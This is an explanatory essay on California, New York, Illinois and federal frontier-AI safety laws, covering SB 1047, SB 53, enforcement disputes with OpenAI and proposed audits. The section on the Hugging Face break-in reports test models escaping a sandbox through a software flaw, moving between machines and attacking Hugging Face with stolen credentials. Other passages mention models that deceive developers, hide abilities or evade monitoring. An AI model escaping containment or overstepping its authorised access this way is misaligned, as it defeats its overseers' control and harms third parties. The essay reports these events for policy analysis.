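Suppose someone uses Beacon's model to attack a water system, and the attorney general sues. Beacon's protocol promised that outside experts would test the model for hacking skills before release, but the company ran short of time and skipped the tests. The state can point to the published promise and the lack of any test results. That is far easier than proving what a careful developer would have done, because Beacon has already written down what it considered necessary. Anthropic had similarly described protocols as public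 records of what companies believed to be a reasonable standard of care.

A company might respond by promising very little in its protocol. The bill discouraged this by considering how the protocol compared with those of other developers, as well as whether the company followed it. That comparison would have been less useful if every large developer had published a weak protocol. Negligence law also addresses this problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Hand held that a whole industry's precautions can fall short of reasonable care. A California court could have reached the same conclusion, but only if it was willing to find every leading AI company's precautions inadequate.

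The bill also set minimum contents for the protocol, a requirement Anthropic had opposed. A developer had to describe its tests, its safeguards, the risks from later modifications and the conditions for shutting the model down. It had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. The attorney general could demand the full text.

### Penalties after harm, injunctions before it

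The main civil penalty was available only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $12 million and then $36 million for Beacon. A violation that caused less than $500 million in damage could still lead to the penalty.

The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. For a $10 billion disaster, these would have mattered far more than the penalty. Developers could not shift this liability to their customers by contract. If a company had set up subsidiaries to escape it, the court could hold the whole group responsible.

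The final bill made injunctions available in more cases, even as it narrowed penalties. According to the Assembly committee's summary of the June text, courts could order a stop to a violation only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final bill listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies for any violation, without that condition. So before any harm occurred, the attorney general could have asked a judge to order Beacon to run the tests it had skipped, or to keep the model off the market until it had.

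In a second letter, sent to Newsom in August, Anthropic (2024) described the power to seek injunctions as substantially narrower than the earlier enforcement scheme but "still a vector for overreach." It also objected that legislators had kept the requirement for cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) also reported a concern that some pre-harm enforcement survived in the audits, since the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors.

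Injunctions were probably a smaller threat than Anthropic feared. The attorney general would first have needed to learn of a violation, mostly from redacted documents, audits and whistleblowers. The attorney general would then have had to persuade a judge who might barely understand the technology that the public needed protection from it, even though no one had yet been harmed. Thezvi thought this a high bar. An injunction also imposes no fine for past violations, so a developer that expected to be caught only occasionally could have skipped its precautions until it was caught.

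### Did the new words weaken the duty?

Thezvi called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard," but pointed out that everyone already owes it under the common law. This is the basis of a familiar objection to the bill, that it was redundant because a careless developer could already be sued after a catastrophe.

One answer is that existing law was less settled than the objection implies. Courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for a stranger's crime, and no court had decided whether an AI developer had a duty to protect the public from its users. The bill would have made clear that it did. Anthropic thought the bill's purpose was mostly to strengthen and clarify ordinary injury law in this way.

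The bill would also have let the attorney general seek an injunction against carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone, with the developer's protocol, test records and annual audit as evidence. Without the bill, a developer could have kept most of that evidence to itself until someone sued.

The change of standard weakened the duty, chiefly for models whose tests were inconclusive. Reasonable assurance would have made the developer responsible for its remaining uncertainty, while reasonable care would have let it release a model despite that uncertainty once it had done what a sensible developer would do. It is hard to tell how much protection was lost, because the bill did not define "assurance" and a California judge might well have used negligence law to interpret it. The loss of civil penalties before harm occurred was probably more important. A developer can reasonably expect to avoid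 a catastrophe that has a 1-in-1,000 chance, so it has more reason to worry about a fine for skipping tests.

### The remaining opposition and the veto

The amendments won over few opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker on August 19 that the bill had gained flexibility and clarity but still had "substantial problems with the underlying construct." Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature, argued that they duplicated federal work and asked for a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to thezvi.

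These complaints had little to do with the difference between reasonable assurance and reasonable care. On August 2, before the amendments, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had warned that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership in AI. When the amended bill failed, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked the governor in similar terms. Senator Wiener, by contrast, called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure" in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, which announced the final Senate vote of 29 to 9.

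Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting mainly to its threshold. Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

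Newsom's point about small models was fair, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But a law that covered them would have reached many more companies, and he was also worried about holding back innovation. His point about high-risk settings applies better to harms such as bias in a hiring tool, where the customer's purpose is known, than to catastrophic misuse. Someone who wants help with a pathogen won't announce it, and may use the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use for recipes.

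Newsom wrote that there was a problem to solve and that California should not leave it to Washington. He said that developers must adopt safety protocols, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that the consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable." He wanted rules based on firmer evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not object in the message to self-certification, the reasonable care standard or the penalties.

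Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom asked academics and other experts to advise him on what he called "workable guardrails." One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 would kill open-source AI.

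## California's SB 53: publish a safety framework, follow it and do not mislead

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Senator Wiener's SB 1047, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a large developer to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, follow the plan, and avoid misleading anyone about it, but does not require any developer to conclude that a model is safe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch."

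### Who owes which duties

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That figure comes from SB 1047, but SB 53 omits the earlier bill's cost test, and it counts later fine-tuning together with the original training. A large frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

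Beacon, the hypothetical company whose model was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, is therefore a frontier developer. It has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Not required | Publish it, comply with it, review it yearly |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
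| Risk from internal use | Not required | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Same |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if about catastrophic risk or its management | Also banned if about following the framework |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The frontier AI framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions that follow, and the review of both before release. The framework must also cover outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must describe its approach to outside testing but need not promise any, so a company that wrote that it relied mainly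 on its own staff would probably comply.

The transparency report is due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Beacon's report could be very short, since it needs little more than the release date, the languages, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The "system cards" that companies already publish with new models can serve as transparency reports. OpenAI's card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, explains how users can limit the websites the model visits. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

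A model that only the company's own staff use needs no transparency report. Large developers instead send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Every frontier developer must tell the same office about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Anthropic wanted that deadline in 2024, when SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish an annual digest of the incidents without naming the companies.

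All of these duties depend on a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. In addition to the harm meeting the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack falls outside this definition, however much damage it does. SB 1047 would have covered that attack if the damage reached $500 million.

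### No required level of safety

SB 1047 as passed would have required reasonable care and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 does neither. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with pathogens and to have senior managers weigh the results. The tests show that a model gives expert-level help. The managers weigh this, decide that the commercial benefits are worth the risk, and release the model with an accurate summary of the results. The company has complied with SB 53 because it did what it promised and told the truth.

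SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so the developer could still lose an ordinary negligence case if someone used the model to hurt people. Its own summary would be strong evidence against it. The California Legislature said in the act's introductory findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care," but the act does not make this a duty.

SB 53 also does not include SB 1047's requirements that developers undergo annual outside audits, be able to shut their models down, and have a senior officer sign a yearly statement of compliance. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for a violation, but the act provides no injunction against the developer and no damages for the public.

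### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Leading AI companies had published safety policies for years before SB 53. A company that broke its own policy might face bad publicity or, at worst, a claim that it had deceived its customers. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The attorney general can establish a violation by comparing what the framework promised with what the company did, without showing that anyone got hurt or that a careful company would have acted differently.

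In 2024, Anthropic was willing to accept this kind of enforcement before harm occurs, but only alongside liability for an inadequate protocol that contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 adds no such liability, so it makes developers keep the promises in their safety frameworks whether or not those promises are adequate.

Precise promises are therefore riskier to make. Suppose Beacon's revenue grows to $600 million and its lawyers are comparing two drafts of its framework. In one, Beacon promises that an outside laboratory will test every model's hacking skills at least 30 days before release. In the other, it says that it "considers external evaluation where appropriate." If Beacon runs short of time and skips the outside test, it breaks the law under the first draft but probably not under the second. A sensible lawyer would recommend the second, although the first is better for the public.

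SB 1047 would have discouraged the vague draft by having courts compare developers' protocols. Under SB 53, the main pressure against vagueness comes from customers, journalists and other governments, who can see that Beacon promises less than its competitors. The attorney general could also argue that a framework with almost no content does not "describe" anything and so violates the publication requirement, but the act sets no minimum quality.

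A developer can also change its promises. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could conceivably drop a promise, release a model the next day and announce the change weeks later. A court might refuse to recognize a change that nobody outside the company had seen, but this is unclear from the text.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, which were among their firmest commitments, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 is not necessarily to blame, since competition also gives companies a reason to drop such promises. But because the law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, it makes an inconvenient promise riskier to leave in place.

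### Misleading statements and honest mistakes

No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances."

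A developer needs both halves of that exception. Suppose Beacon announces that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and this turns out to be false:

- If Beacon ran thorough tests and they missed the ability, the statement was honest and reasonable, and the exception protects it.
- If the executive who approved the statement believed it but never asked why half the tests had crashed, it was honest but probably unreasonable. Beacon has no protection.
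- If the executive had seen a test in which the model did help, Beacon lied.

SB 53 is easier to enforce than the perjury clause in SB 1047's early drafts, because a company can violate SB 53 by making a false statement carelessly. The penalty is a fine on the company.

The exception covers only statements, so good faith would not excuse a developer that misunderstands its own framework and skips a test the framework requires. A court might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation, because the developer acted in good faith.

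### A maximum of $1 million

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier draft allowed up to $10 million. For any company large enough to face the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Under SB 1047, even Beacon could have faced $12 million for a first violation, though normally only after harm had occurred.

The total could be higher if a court found several violations, but SB 53 does not explain how to count them. A company that skips the same promised test on three models might have committed one violation or three. Either way, if a month's delay would cost a developer tens of millions of dollars in sales, the fine alone gives it little reason to wait. Bad publicity and the risk that plaintiffs could use a proven violation in later lawsuits probably matter more.

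The penalty clause also applies only to large developers. While Beacon stays under $500 million in revenue, it must report incidents and not mislead the public, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to do so. The attorney general would have to find another law to use against it.

### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated it. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. The policy called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026,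 *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its internal safety advisers agreed. It conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card published with the model.

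Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Encode was one of SB 53's three sponsors, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, so he is not a neutral reader. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

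The allegation is plausible but unproven, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's defense would be stronger if it had published its narrower reading of the policy before it needed it. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. But it is hard to accuse a company of misleading people about an interpretation it explains in a public document. That leaves the question of what the policy meant, which would have been difficult to raise if the policy had been vaguer.

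The Midas Project's next complaint, in September, relied on a more specific promise. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention tiers.

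OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. If OpenAI never did that assessment, it appears to have broken its promise. If it did but left the results out of the system cards, it appears to have omitted something the transparency report must summarize. This complaint is harder to answer than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, and it was possible only because OpenAI had made a promise outsiders could check.

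Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the first alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is."

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with no general internet access. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's models broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

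Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one stronger model that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, but the state took the view that SB 53 did not require a report, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, explained. The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

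- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

OpenAI had lost control of its models, but no one died or was injured, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting the escape is deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the escape was reportable, but would have to show that the models had deceived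 OpenAI, not just exploited a flaw in its software, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured.

Wiener initially defended SB 53. In July, he told KQED that he had worked hard to produce a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would sign, though he did not consider the work finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying it was a mistake to choose the narrower law and that Newsom should have accepted the original.

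OpenAI also asked for a stronger law, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. In August, it proposed that California require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and strengthen security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought the added costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but also that the protections might be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI had cited the cost to small companies as an argument against state regulation.

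### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

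The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, after OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that they were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public with assurances about monitoring and secure sandboxes. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

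The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. Bonta had not announced a case seeking SB 53's own penalty by early December 2026.

The older laws let him ask for remedies that SB 53 does not provide, including an injunction and an order to remove the danger. He could use those laws without a catastrophe and without waiting for OpenAI to file an incident report. But he had the advantage of a real victim. It would be harder to sue a developer for creating a public nuisance if its sandbox were equally weak but its models had not yet escaped.

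OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing. A framework could describe that arrangement accurately and satisfy SB 53, even if the monitoring did not work.

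### "Trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report defends SB 53's mix of company-designed precautions and official checks as a way to gather the evidence needed for lasting rules. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI risks have become serious and documented since the law passed, and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

The need for evidence is a good argument for disclosure, and the Midas Project's complaints support it. The Midas Project, an outside group with no legal powers, compared OpenAI's published promises with its published results and found apparent gaps. Before SB 53, OpenAI would have had less reason to publish either in that form.

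Officials do much less checking. SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or inspect a laboratory. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that companies write and reports of incidents that companies decide are reportable. The Hugging Face break-in was a serious failure that happened to hurt nobody, which is the kind of evidence a learning system needs, but the law did not require OpenAI to report it. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California should go further than SB 53. They want the state to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build up its capacity to evaluate models.

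### Executive order N-9-26

Newsom moved toward mandatory checks on September 18, 2026. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider four ideas:

- placing independent verification organizations (IVOs) inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits
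- requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test continually
- adding loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones to the list developers must report

The order also gave the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the application procedures and criteria for IVOs under SB 813, which Newsom had signed earlier that month. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) observed that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

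The recommendations went beyond what the order had asked for. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, called for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

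SB 53 lets a developer comply by following a weak safety plan, and state standards would address that weakness. Whether the standards would amount to pre-release approval depends on details the announcement left out, especially whether a developer could release a model that failed an independent test. The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature enacts them, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

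## New York, Illinois and Washington: a release ban removed, outside checks added

New York and Illinois have since passed laws modeled on SB 53. New York at first also banned releases that were too risky, but it dropped the ban about three months later. Illinois added annual outside audits. A bill in Congress would require licensed organizations to assess the largest developers. The Trump administration has already made one company withdraw two models without any licensing law.

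### How New York's ban would have worked

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable ..." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

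The bill would have let the developer judge the risk itself. Before release, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It had to send state officials a redacted copy of the protocol, but it did not have to send them a conclusion about the model or wait for a reply. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require an executive to sign a certificate.

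The act would have covered Beacon, the hypothetical developer that spent $120 million on computing power. Suppose Beacon's tests suggested that its model might help someone make a pathogen, but the company decided that its safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. It could release the model the same day. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could immediately sue for a penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation, and ask a judge for an injunction.

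SB 1047 as passed had a similar ban, but it normally allowed penalties only after someone had suffered harm. New York's act had no such condition. Even a company that tested thoroughly and honestly misjudged the risk would have broken the law under it, although the penalty depended on the severity of the violation.

The definition of critical harm narrowed the ban. Harm from a person's misuse of a model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. The misuse also had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did. A bioterrorist attack can be foreseeable without being probable, so the attorney general might have struggled to win the case against Beacon.

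### Why the ban went, and what is left

Hochul signed the 2025 act on the condition that legislators amend it. She complained in her memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The release ban was an obvious target for that complaint because the act did not define an unreasonable risk. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what the phrase meant. That overstates the attorney general's power, since a judge would have had the final say, but developers would have had to guess at the meaning until a judge ruled.

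Legislators chose to copy California rather than define the phrase or tell an agency to issue guidance. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the end of the ban among the changes that aligned the two laws. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and dropped the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction. Cooley adds that they removed an annual audit requirement, but S6953-B, the Senate bill listed in the amendments as the one they replace, did not require audits.

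The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, but they may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk if they keep their commitments and describe the risk truthfully. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical to California's. One small difference in wording is that New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A New York court might therefore be less willing to accept a vague framework.

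New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But it copied California's definition of an incident, so OpenAI could have made the same argument there for not reporting its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

The largest addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers pay for the office and must file a disclosure statement with it before they can build, release or run a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a license, but the office cannot reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

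The office can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, a power California's law does not give its own agency. The office could use this power to get much better information from developers, but probably not to bring back the release ban, because legislators deliberately removed the ban from the act.

### Illinois: checking promises against conduct

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes most of its rules from California and New York but adds an annual audit by an independent third party. DLA Piper (2026) noted in July that no other AI law in the country required one. California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, and the audits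 begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, though the audit is limited in scope. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the first chamber, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to publish a framework, follow it and report on its models. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

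A company can pass a compliance audit with a bad safety plan. Suppose Beacon has grown large enough for the law to apply, and it promises in its framework that its own staff will spend two days testing each model's knowledge of pathogens before managers decide on release. The auditor finds the test records and the minutes of the managers' meeting, and reports that Beacon did what it promised. An auditor of the plan's adequacy would also have to decide whether two days of testing could reveal a dangerous ability, whether Beacon's danger threshold was too high, and whether its safeguards worked.

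The compliance audit is much easier. The auditor can compare Beacon's promises with its records, and two competent auditors should usually agree. To judge adequacy, an auditor needs a standard that doesn't come from the developer, and Illinois supplies none. A good standard would be hard to write while researchers still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities.

Even so, an auditor with access to internal records could settle some disputes that outsiders cannot. When the Midas Project complained that OpenAI's system cards omitted the risk tiers the company had promised, it could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped the assessments or only left them out of the cards.

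However, audits strengthen the incentive SB 53 already gives developers to promise little, and Illinois sets no minimum level of safety to counter it.

The audit also comes too late to control a particular release. A developer could release a model in February and learn from its auditor in December that it had skipped a promised test. A bad report brings no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can use it in a suit for violating the framework, which carries the same maximum penalties as in New York. The developer alone still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

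### The FRONTIER bill's benefit-risk test

A U.S. House bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, would add an outside judgment of adequacy. The bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is still a proposal, and the text dated July 22, 2026, had blanks for its number and committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. An earlier bipartisan draft, the "Great American AI Act," also relied on licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to DLA Piper.

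The bill sorts developers by their size over the previous three years:

| Developer | Size | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | None |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual audit of compliance with its framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuous assessment of adequacy by an IVO |

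The bill's compliance audit is nearly the same as Illinois's. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a developer could no longer comply by following any plan it chose.

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines these as precautions good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The IVO would report at least every six months and cover models the company used only internally. The Under Secretary would license the IVO after approving its methods, but would not approve individual models.

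The benefit-risk test can be weaker than ordinary negligence law. Suppose a company far bigger than Beacon expects its model to bring $5 billion in benefits. The model also has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, so the expected loss is $200 million. As in Beacon's case, reasonable care would require the company to spend $50 million on safeguards that would halve that chance. Under the benefit-risk test, the company could skip them because the benefits are already 25 times the expected loss.

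The test is harder to pass when the possible harm is enormous. If the same model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, and the IVO counted each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would fail. Either result depends on guesses about probability and on a forecast of benefits that the developer has an incentive to inflate. The bill also does not specify whose benefits count.

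A failing assessment would not block a release. The IVO would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them. The IVO would then give its opinion of that response, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the original assessment. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing to cooperate with the IVO, but none for failing the assessment. Commerce could write rules about when corrective action is mandatory, though that clause is among the provisions on licensing IVOs and may apply only to IVOs.

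The IVO would have a reason to be strict, because it could lose its license if a model it had verified later failed the test, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also use this power without an IVO's report, and on any frontier developer, whatever its size. A violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

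The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary's power to suspend models less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary suspend a model that poses such a risk today, even if no disaster is close. So the bill leaves the first decision to the developer but gives the government broad power to overrule it.

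### The dispute over state law

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether existing state obligations would survive.

By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to Cooley. The usual argument for preemption is that developers should not have to follow a patchwork of state rules. The three state laws are similar enough that developers face few differences so far, but reporting deadlines, filings and audits already vary, and New York's office can add requirements. The argument against preemption is that the states acted while Congress did not. Newsom wrote in his 2024 veto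 message that California should not leave the problem to the federal government. The bill would probably also block the independent testing and verification that his administration recommended in November.

A developer can comply with Illinois's law by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognized as equivalent, but the engrossed text allows this only if the federal standard requires independent audits.

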